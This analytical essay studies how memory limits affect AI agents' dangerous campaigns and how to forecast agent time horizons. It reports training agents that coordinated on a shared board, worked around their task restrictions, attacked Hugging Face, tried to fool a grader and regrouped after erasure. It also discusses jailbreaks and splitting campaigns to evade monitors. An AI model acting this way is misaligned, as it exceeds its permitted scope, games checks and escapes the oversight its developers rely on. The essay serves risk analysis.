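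About ten hours after the board began, the agent that had started it found a newer agent working on the same exercise with a much larger remaining budget, and handed over its notes. The notes showed that the first agent had already checked one line of enquiry, so the newer agent decided not to repeat it. The newer agent then organised the work of hundreds of others. Anthropic designed the same kind of handover for its coding agents, but here the agents arranged it themselves.

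Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. They add that nobody can be sure without experiments, and that some of the coordination may have been a distraction. In one case, an agent gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. The investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of the transcripts, and they warn that this may have made the attackers seem better coordinated than they were.

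The group's worst mistake came from a false belief and had little to do with forgetting. Within hours, the agents had found answers that would have earned full marks. They did not submit them because they wrongly believed that an automatic grader would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained that way. The agent that began the board passed this belief to its successor along with everything else. The shared memory that kept the project together also preserved this error, and hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool a check that did not exist.

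A Chinese press account, 极客公园's *OpenAI内部，AI建立了三代“文明”* (2026), describes an earlier wave of the same behaviour. Agents in training were exchanging messages by May 12 and continued until their traffic crashed a server on July 4. OpenAI erased the messages during the repair without realising what they were for. Wijk and colleagues date the erasure to July 6. New runs began on the evening of July 7, and by 17:00 the next day some agents were communicating again.

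Erasing the group's shared memory therefore delayed the next group by less than a day. A likely reason, according to the press account, is that agents that cooperated had scored better in training, so training strengthened the habit. Deleting notes removes what a group has learned about its current project, but not a habit trained into the model.

The outside investigation focused on July 7 to 13 (Fortune, 2026), so most public information about the weeks before and after comes from OpenAI.

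### Other limits on a campaign

The record of a failed campaign should contain signs of what stopped it.

| Limit | Sign that it stopped the campaign | What better memory would change |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The agent repeats failed attempts or contradicts its own findings | A great deal |
| Skill | The agent knows what it has tried and still can't pass an obstacle | Little, unless it was wasting time on repeats |
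| Access | The agent never finds a way in | Little |
| Detection and defence | Defenders shut out an agent that was still making progress | Longer runs would give defenders more time |
| Refusals | The model declines, or its provider closes the account | Uncertain |
| Money | The run reaches its budget while results are still improving | Less repeated work, so lower cost |
| Human direction | The agent stalls or pursues the wrong aim until a person steps in | Fewer interventions |

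Agents' skill is improving fast, but a lack of it still stops them at the hardest targets. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* found that the model could consistently exploit serious weaknesses in a range of systems but did not succeed against fully hardened ones. AISI also describes Zero Energy as a hardened target, so the two evaluators may define "hardened" differently.

Irregular's results also suggest that avoiding detection is a separate ability from attacking. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% on simulated network attacks, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 100% on finding and exploiting weaknesses, up from 85%, but it scored only 52% on evasion, compared with Sol's 51%. Since Zero Energy had no active defenders, AISI's perfect scores do not show whether an agent that attacks this well can also stay hidden. The research organisation RAND argues in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach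 of novices* that evaluators should add active defenders to their tests.

Refusals limit some attackers much more than others. In OpenAI's tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals are a weaker barrier with open-weight models, which anyone can download. According to TechInformed, the safeguards of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from Moonshot, did not prevent it from attempting offensive operations in an evaluation. But Kimi K3 succeeded on none of 41 tasks, while the most capable comparison models succeeded on an average of 20. For now, an attacker who chooses an open-weight model to avoid refusals has to use a somewhat less capable model.

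A median run costs $168, so money is a minor limit on a single attempt, and an attacker could afford dozens of tries at a target like Zero Energy. Access may depend partly on luck. The agents in the Hugging Face attack found working login credentials left exposed on the internet. Without those credentials, they might have searched longer for a way in or given up.

I would therefore rank detection, refusals and skill ahead of memory as limits on leading models attacking networks. Memory is more likely to be the main limit for weaker models, agents in poor scaffolds and campaigns that can't be hurried.

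### The case for a brake, and the replies

The best evidence that memory can be what limits an agent is OpenAI's puzzle result, in which the same model did three times as well after a change to what it could remember. If some of today's attacks fail for the same reason, anyone who turns on the right settings could make them succeed without waiting for a better model. The Hugging Face attack also shows that agents with shared notes can keep a large project going even as individual agents are reset or replaced. Criminals can also use memory improvements made for accountants or programmers.

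An agent that works fast enough may not need a long memory. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest success on Zero Energy took less than a working day. Speed also gives defenders less time to react. If a security team has an even chance of noticing an intruder in any 24 hours, an attack that takes 42.6 hours, GPT-6 Astra's median, would finish unnoticed 29% of the time. An attack that takes 15.4 hours, GPT-6.2 Astra's median, would finish unnoticed 64% of the time. A faster agent might make more noise per hour, which would narrow this gap. Better memory lets an agent continue for longer, but every extra hour gives the defenders another chance to notice it.

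Working faster can't shorten every campaign. A fraud that depends on winning someone's trust has to wait for that person to reply, and some plans depend on events that occur once a month. An agent running such a campaign has to keep track of it for weeks, but it may need to remember only a little, because waiting produces hardly any text. A file with the victim's name, the story told so far and the date of the next message might take up a few hundred tokens. The argument that memory limits hold back dangerous campaigns is strongest for slow ones that also involve thousands of linked decisions that can't be divided up, and it's hard to name many of those.

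Operators can also supply the continuity that agents lack. A three-week campaign might rely on an agent that loses track after about eight hours. If a person checks in every eight hours and spends 15 minutes getting it back on course, the campaign requires about 16 hours of human attention, or two working days. An intelligence agency or an organised criminal group can easily spare that much staff time. In the espionage campaign, operators stepped in at only a few points, and the progress files that Claude wrote let them resume work after an interruption.

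A check-in helps only if the operator can tell that the agent has gone wrong. An experienced attacker will notice a repeated mistake, but a novice may tell the agent to continue. Better memory may therefore help novices more than it helps experts, and RAND's report suggests that agents are already bringing novices closer to serious attacks.

Sometimes the target preserves the agent's progress. RAND observed one model saving time and money by exploiting what a different model had already done to a system. The second model did not need to remember anything about the earlier attack. If defenders only partly repair a system, a new agent with an empty context may be able to start where the last one stopped.

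More reassuringly, an agent that stores notes on its plans leaves evidence for investigators to read. Wijk and colleagues looked for the agent behind each of 100 randomly sampled messages, and concluded that their transcripts covered the agents responsible for well over 95% of activity on the board. Some agents tried to edit or delete messages, but the investigators found no case of this succeeding.

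Evidence of this kind mostly helps after the damage is done. The Washington Post's *AI models are breaking out of their cages. Their creators are scrambling* (2026) reports that OpenAI's staff did not notice the agents' cooperation for weeks, even though it happened on the company's own systems. Wijk and colleagues also used about $400,000 of computing credit in six days to read the notes. A human attacker who keeps notes on a private computer leaves even less for defenders to find, especially if the agent runs on an open-weight model, because then no outside provider sees its prompts.

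Given these replies, memory limits may still slow dangerous campaigns, but much less than the four-step argument suggests. In network intrusions, leading agents already work long enough to succeed under test conditions, so further gains in memory would mostly make attacks cheaper. In slow campaigns, a few notes or an occasional human check may be enough to make up for lost context. I expect memory gains to have the largest effect where an attacker has a capable model but a bad scaffold, because the attacker can improve the scaffold without a new model or much skill.

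### When an agent forgets a safety rule

Forgetting can also make an agent more dangerous, because the lost information may be a rule that was keeping it safe. *Long-running AI agents quietly drop compliance rules* (Anand, September 2026) describes an agent that spends days checking a company's records. On day nine it loses a rule from its original instructions and carries on without an error message until auditors discover the problem weeks later.

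The example is hypothetical, and Anand names no study in which agents lost rules this way. The article does mention "lost in the middle", the research term for models overlooking information in the middle of a long prompt. That effect is evidence for a possible mechanism, but it doesn't show how often working agents break rules because of it.

The danger depends on where the rule is. Scaffolds that use compaction typically keep the original instructions unchanged, so a rule in those instructions should survive. Anand's account of a rule pushed out of memory fits a scaffold that drops the oldest text without protecting the instructions. Rules that arrive later are more likely to be lost. If a user writes "don't contact any customers" in the third hour of a run, the scaffold may treat the message as ordinary history, and a summary may leave it out as a minor detail. An agent can lose its own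 caution in the same way. If it notices in the second hour that a request looks like part of an attack, but the summary records only the remaining tasks, it may continue after compaction with work that it would have refused earlier.

These failures are plausible, and an evaluator could measure them with the replay method used for lost facts. The evaluator would give the same rule at the start of some runs and halfway through others, then compare violations before and after compaction.

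Better memory can't stop an agent from breaking a rule it already remembers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had clear instructions to use only one specified weakness in each exercise. They discussed this restriction at length and worked hard to get around it. They also recognised that the attack was outside their task, but joined in because they thought it would help the group.

Anand recommends putting important rules in separate software that checks each action before it takes effect. As long as the agent can't tamper with that software, the check works whether the agent has forgotten the rule or decided to break it. Repeating a rule beside the current step is easier but helps only with forgetting. Developers can also train models to keep following rules for longer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer runs, though resisting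 a deliberate trick is different from following a rule that a summary has left out.

Safeguards also depend on memory. If an attacker splits a campaign into short sessions, each one may look harmless to a monitor that checks only that session. OpenAI says its monitoring systems now take more context into account for users it considers high-risk. Splitting a campaign gets around the agent's poor memory and can also exploit the monitor's, so giving the provider's monitor a better memory may do more to stop such a campaign than giving the agent a worse one.

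### Human misuse and agents acting on their own

Memory has different effects when a person misuses an agent and when an agent causes harm on its own initiative, so the two need separate estimates. A person who misuses an agent supplies the aim and usually the money and access. They can also restart a confused agent, correct its plan or replace it with another model, so memory mainly affects how much human labour the campaign takes. The person still has to get past refusals and may lose the account, as the group in the espionage campaign did.

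An agent acting on its own has no operator to remind it of its aim, so the campaign may end if a compaction removes that aim. In principle, this makes memory a more serious limit than in cases of human misuse, and better memory would make a larger difference. The Hugging Face attack shows how agents can get around this limit without a human. They wrote down what they were trying to do, and newcomers read it and joined. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack took part.

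Those agents still depended on OpenAI for their computers and budgets. At about 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the runs stopped at once, for reasons that Wijk and colleagues could not determine. All 11 of the attack's most important coordinators were gone by early that morning. Their notes remained, but activity fell sharply because few agents were left to act on them. After July 13, a new wave of agents rediscovered the board and adopted a method for signing messages that the earlier agents had invented.

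Stopping one set of agents therefore did not end the behaviour, because the developer had not yet found what they had left behind. How soon someone notices probably limits campaigns of this kind more than the agents' memory does. AISI contained its own incident about an hour after its security team discovered it, whereas OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages since May.

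## Building and updating the forecast

A forecast of how long agents can work starts from a measured time horizon and a trend, and each later step corrects for something the measurement left out. Working in a fixed order makes it easier to avoid correcting for the same thing twice:

1. Fix the question, including the model, scaffold, type of task, success level, budget, human help and date.
2. Choose the benchmark whose tasks most resemble the work in question.
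3. Set a trend, with at least one faster and one slower alternative.
4. Choose error curves for converting between success levels, and give each a weight.
5. Adjust for a better scaffold or better outside checks than the tested agents had.
6. Adjust for differences between the test tasks and the real work.
7. State a range and the observations that would change it.

One example of a question to forecast is when METR will first report that a public model has a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours on the task suite from November 2026. That is a working month, or a twelfth of a 2,000-hour working year. METR's suite is the obvious benchmark for this question, but the simulated businesses are a better starting point for forecasting whether an agent can run a shop.

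The question should also specify what happens if METR can't measure a horizon that long. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers December to February, described the suite released in January as already nearly saturated. The November suite could also have too few hard tasks, and the forecast would then never resolve.

### Setting the trend

If horizons double every *D* months, the time needed to get from today's horizon *h* to a target *L* is

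months = *D* × log₂(*L*/*h*)

Going from 27 hours to 167 takes 2.63 doublings.

| Trend | Doubling time | Months from November 2026 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical break, with horizons growing twice as fast as in November | 1.8 months | 4.7 | April 2027 |
| METR's November trend | 3.6 months | 9.5 | September 2027 |
| WeirdML trend | 4.8 months | 12.6 | December 2027 |
| METR's trend for 2019–2025 | 7 months | 18 | June 2028 |

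Each date holds only if its trend continues. The WeirdML figure comes from *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to a different set of machine-learning problems. It gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of 38 hours, about three times METR's figure for the same model, so its doubling time is safer to use than its absolute horizons.

The forecast depends heavily on which period the forecaster fits. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 135 days for that year, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically. The 7-month trend has survived a change of tasks, since METR (2026) got the same 196 days after replacing its newer estimates with ones from the January suite. But it covers years in which developers trained models very differently, so the November trend deserves more weight in forecasts for the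 next year. The 7-month trend should still get some weight, because some of the recent speed may come from a rapid increase in reinforcement learning that companies can't sustain.

There is also some evidence for a faster trend. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up the company's own research. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

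METR measured the 3.6-month doubling time on public models in November, so it already includes whatever part of the speed-up had reached them by then. Only a further acceleration would justify halving it and using the 1.8-month row.

The growth rate could also change gradually. If each doubling took 10% less time than the one before, the horizon would reach 167 hours in 8.7 months, compared with 9.5 months at a constant doubling time. The same formula would make the horizon infinite after 36 months. Whether the doubling time is changing therefore matters little for forecasts of the coming year but matters a lot for forecasts of 2029. The uneven difficulty that Nguyen and Fithian found is another reason for caution about long extrapolations.

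### Converting to higher success rates

A company that wants agents to finish a month's work 80% of the time will have to wait longer, by an amount that depends on the error curve.

| Curve | Extra wait at 3.6 months | 80% date | Extra wait at 7 months | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 5.9 months | March 2028 | 11.4 months | May 2029 |
| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 9 months | June 2028 | 17.5 months | November 2029 |

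The calculation assumes that the ratio between the two horizons stays constant as models improve. This is reasonable so far, because METR finds that the trends at 50% and 80% have been very similar.

When curves disagree, it is better to average their probabilities than their dates. Under the three curves fitted to a 27-hour horizon, an agent had an 8%, 22% or 26% chance of completing a 100-hour task. A forecaster who gives half the weight to the log-logistic curve and a quarter each to the Weibull and constant-hazard curves would estimate about 20%. The weights are a judgement, and publishing them lets readers substitute their own.

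### What the trend already includes

A measured trend already includes most of the gains from better memory so far. METR tested each new model with whatever skill at long tasks its developer had trained into it, using a scaffold that suited it. If models and scaffolds got steadily better at carrying information forward over those years, that improvement is part of the slope. A forecaster who adds a yearly increase for better memory to the 3.6-month trend counts the same gain twice.

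An extra adjustment is justified if the scaffold in use is better than the tested one, or if there is reason to expect a break in the trend. In February, METR (2026) tested whether popular commercial scaffolds were better than ReAct and Triframe, the two general scaffolds it had used for most of its measurements. Before each action, Triframe uses separate model calls to give advice, propose actions and rate the proposals. Claude Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of resampled versions of the data, practically a tie. GPT-5 did better in Codex than in Triframe in only 14.5%.

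METR reran Claude Code with 32 million tokens instead of 8 million, in case it had needed more, but the horizon barely changed. For these two models, the right multiplier for switching to their makers' scaffolds was therefore about 1. The commercial scaffolds may have had a slight handicap because developers built them for work alongside a person. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although no user was present.

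The result may not hold for much longer tasks. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a spring 2026 post from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, argues that scaffolding becomes quite important once a task would naturally fill at least a third of the model's context window. Few of the tasks in METR's earlier suites were that large, but many month-long tasks would be.

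Suppose a new scaffold doubles the length of task that a model can complete. This is more than the factor of 1.0 to 1.5 that seems likely for leading models, but it makes the arithmetic simple. Reaching the 167-hour horizon then takes one fewer doubling, so it arrives 3.6 months sooner on the November trend, in May 2027, and 7 months sooner on the 7-month trend.

The gain raises the trend line once without changing its slope. It counts towards the 167-hour question only if METR tests models in the new scaffold. Once METR does, its next measurement will include the gain, so the forecaster should remove the adjustment.

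Recovery raises the same problem, so an adjustment for it should cover only outside checks that the tested agents lacked.

### From test tasks to real work

The type of work often requires the largest adjustment. Redwood Research estimated in March that 50% horizons were about 20 times longer than METR's on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need few new ideas. For tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work, it estimated horizons a third to a half as long as METR's.

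The factor of 20 comes largely from recovery, since an agent with good tests can keep improving its program for as long as the budget lasts. In two trial projects that would have taken people 3 to 30 years, Redwood Research's agents completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work. They needed an hour or two of human guidance at the start and occasional reminders later. A forecaster who has already multiplied the horizon by 20 because the work is easy to check shouldn't multiply it again for good tests.

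Applying that factor to the November result gives 540 hours, so agents would already be well past a working month on this kind of software. A factor of two or three in the other direction would delay the date by four to six months on the November trend.

Naam argues for a much longer delay. At 80% success, benchmark horizons are 33 and 41 times as long as company horizons, a gap of about five doublings, or 18 to 19 months. Naam also reports that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolated. By Naam's reconstruction, the best models had an 80% benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours on September 1, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure.

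That reconstruction looks too high. In November, Kinniment and colleagues measured about the same number of hours at 50% success, which implies an 80% horizon of roughly four to nine hours. Using those figures would cut the ratio from 133 to between 20 and 45. This correction is rough because the suites differ, but the gap is still very large.

Other evidence suggests that AI performance on work inside organisations lags behind performance on benchmarks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of its employees. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration in AI capabilities was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers, and warned that other work may not have sped up as much.

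If agents are improving more slowly on real work than on the benchmark, the forecast should use a separate trend for real work instead of adding a fixed number of months to the benchmark trend. For example, an internal horizon of nine hours that doubled every seven months would take about 29 months to reach 167 hours, which would be in spring 2029. Redwood Research didn't think in March that the gap was growing quickly, and Naam's evidence covers only a few months, so it seems sensible to calculate the forecast with both methods.

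### Stating a range and updating it

Suppose a forecaster wants to estimate the chance that METR will have measured a 167-hour horizon by the end of 2027. The weights below are illustrative. The calculation assumes that the 95% interval for METR's measurement extends a factor of two in either direction, about as wide as the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 on the January suite.

| Doubling time | Weight now | Chance of 167 hours by end of 2027 | Predicted horizon in May 2027 | Weight if METR measures 48 hours in May |
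|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 50% | 98% | 86 hours | 24% |
| 4.8 months | 30% | 62% | 64 hours | 39% |
| 7 months | 20% | 8% | 49 hours | 37% |

Multiplying each chance by its current weight and adding the results gives 69%. The last column shows how one new measurement would change the weights. The forecaster multiplies each old weight by how well that trend predicted the new result, then rescales the weights to add up to 100%. A measurement of 48 hours almost exactly matches the slow trend's prediction, but raises that trend's weight only from 20% to 37%, because a result this far from the other trends' predictions is still quite possible if one of them is correct. With the new weights, the chance falls from 69% to 51%. A full recalculation would also revise the starting level and give a somewhat lower figure.

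To tell readers in advance what would lower the probability, the forecaster could then publish a sentence such as, "There is a 69% chance that METR will report a 50% horizon of at least 167 hours by the end of 2027, and this will fall to about 50% if the best model is still at 48 hours in May."

These weights don't account for a break in the trend. Anyone who takes METR's assessment of Anthropic seriously should add a row for a faster trend and take its weight from the other rows.

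### Forecasting a dangerous campaign

A longer horizon doesn't by itself say how likely harm is, because someone also has to attempt a campaign and the attempt has to work. The chance of harm in a given period is the product of three probabilities:

*P*(harm) = *P*(capability) × *P*(attempt, given capability) × *P*(success, given capability and an attempt)

A forecaster might want to estimate the chance that, during 2027, an agent working alone after launch will complete a two-week fraud that takes more than $1 million. All the numbers in this example are invented. The forecaster might put the chance that a capable enough agent is available to criminals at 40%, the chance that someone then makes a serious attempt at 50%, and the chance that an attempt succeeds at 20%. Multiplying these gives 4%.

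Steady improvement in memory changes these figures a little. If it raised the chance of capability to 50% and of success to 22%, the result would be 5.5%. Suppose instead that a developer releases an open-weight model as good as the leading closed ones, with safeguards that users can remove, so refusals and account bans no longer limit the attackers. If the chance of an attempt rose to 80% and of success to 40%, the result would be about 13%.

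If the forecaster thinks there is a 25% chance of such a release early in the year, the combined forecast is about 6%. Publishing both conditional forecasts, 4% without the release and 13% with it, is more useful because everyone will soon know which one applies.

Suddenly losing a limit is most dangerous when agents' other abilities have improved while it was in place. Suppose refusals stop 95% of attempts, and agents succeed in 30% of the remaining attempts at the start of a year and 60% at the end. The overall success rate would rise from 1.5% to 3%, which would look like slow, manageable growth. If refusals then disappeared, the overall rate would jump to 60%, and a forecast that extended the earlier trend would miss the jump.

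Repeated attempts help less when an agent can succeed against only some targets. With 20 independent attempts that each have a 5% chance, at least one succeeds 64% of the time. But suppose the agent can succeed against only a tenth of targets, and half its attempts on those work. Its average success rate is still 5%, but 20 attempts on one randomly chosen target would produce a success only about 10% of the time. Repeated runs of METR's tasks suggest that agents' successes are often concentrated in this way.

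An agent acting on its own initiative can make an attempt without a criminal deciding to start one. The probability of such an attempt depends on how many agents are running, what their training has rewarded and whether anyone is watching, so it needs a separate estimate.

### How earlier forecasts did

Cotra's January 2026 forecast of a 24-hour horizon followed the first three steps closely. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. Horizons had doubled a little under twice a year since 2019, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours by December. She went higher because growth might have sped up recently.

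The result for Claude Opus 4.6 led her to raise the forecast to over 100 hours in March. She no longer found it plausible that agents would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months of progress. She thought METR might be unable to build tasks hard enough to test the new forecast.

METR did build harder tasks. If the best public models keep doubling every 3.6 months from November's 27 hours, they will reach about 35 hours by the end of December, within her January range of 15 to 40. The cautious forecast therefore seems to have done better, and the March revision seems to have put too much weight on one very uncertain measurement.

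The change of task suite makes this much less certain. If horizons on the new suite doubled every 3.6 months over the past year, the best model of November 2025 would have scored about 2.7 hours on it. That model scored about five hours on the old suite, so the new tasks may give results about half as long. The November 2026 result would then equal about 50 hours on the old suite, above the January range but well below 100. This conversion is too rough to tell which forecast was better.

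The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has revised its forecasts more often. *AI 2027* is a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research and rapidly becomes superintelligent. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They later raised the figure to about 75% as more data came in.

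The group then moved its forecasts earlier. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) shortened their estimates of the current horizon doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 months. Kokotajlo also moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for an "automated coder", an AI that a leading company would keep over all its human software engineers.

In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) pointed out two large weaknesses in using time horizons for this purpose: nobody knows what horizon an automated coder would need, and people disagree strongly about whether the trend will keep bending upwards. They began to prefer measuring how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, though their forecast dates changed only slightly.

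Three months later the forecasts changed a great deal. In response to METR's assessment of Anthropic, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. A company with this level of AI would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of reaching this level before 2029.

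Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI was progressing at 1.7 times its historical rate. Under their most aggressive model from August, a speed-up that large by November had less than a 4% chance. This suggests their forecast range was too narrow, though a single surprise could also be bad luck. They have not settled on an explanation. The surprise would be much smaller if the true value were near the bottom of METR's range.

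Their new dates also depend on the method. Extending an estimated trend in AI's research judgement gives July or September 2027, while extending employees' reports of how much AI speeds them up gives mid-2028. Keeping only the runs of the group's main model that match the 1.7 figure gives a median of February 2027.

These dates are for a superhuman researcher rather than a 167-hour horizon, so none of them can be used directly in the working-month forecast. They do justify giving moderate weight to a break in the trend, but no more than that, because the revision rests mostly on one heavily redacted report. The AI Futures Project was reacting to METR's assessment, so counting the two as separate evidence would be another kind of double counting.

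### What to watch

| Observation | How to change the forecast |
|---|---|
| On the November suite, METR measures a horizon far from 86 hours in May 2027 | Shift weight to a faster or slower trend, allowing for the width of the interval |
| METR changes its tasks again | Start from the new level, and don't draw a line between results from different suites |
| A new scaffold helps the same model more as tasks get longer | Multiply the horizon by the measured gain once; remove the adjustment when METR's own tests include the scaffold |
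| Internal horizons at OpenAI and Google grow as fast as METR's | Keep the gap between tests and work fixed; if they grow more slowly, give real work its own trend |
| Models start to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees | Shorten the delay for work that is hard to check |
| A less redacted assessment finds that AI research is speeding up further | Raise the weight on a break in the trend; lower it if the speed-up is nearer 1.3 times |
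| An open-weight model matches the leading closed models on cyber tasks | Raise the chances of attempt and success immediately |
| Agents take over test networks that have active defenders | Raise the chance of success for intrusions; lower it if they fail repeatedly |
| Companies start to notice misbehaving agents within hours instead of weeks | Lower the chance of success for long campaigns, especially those that agents start themselves |
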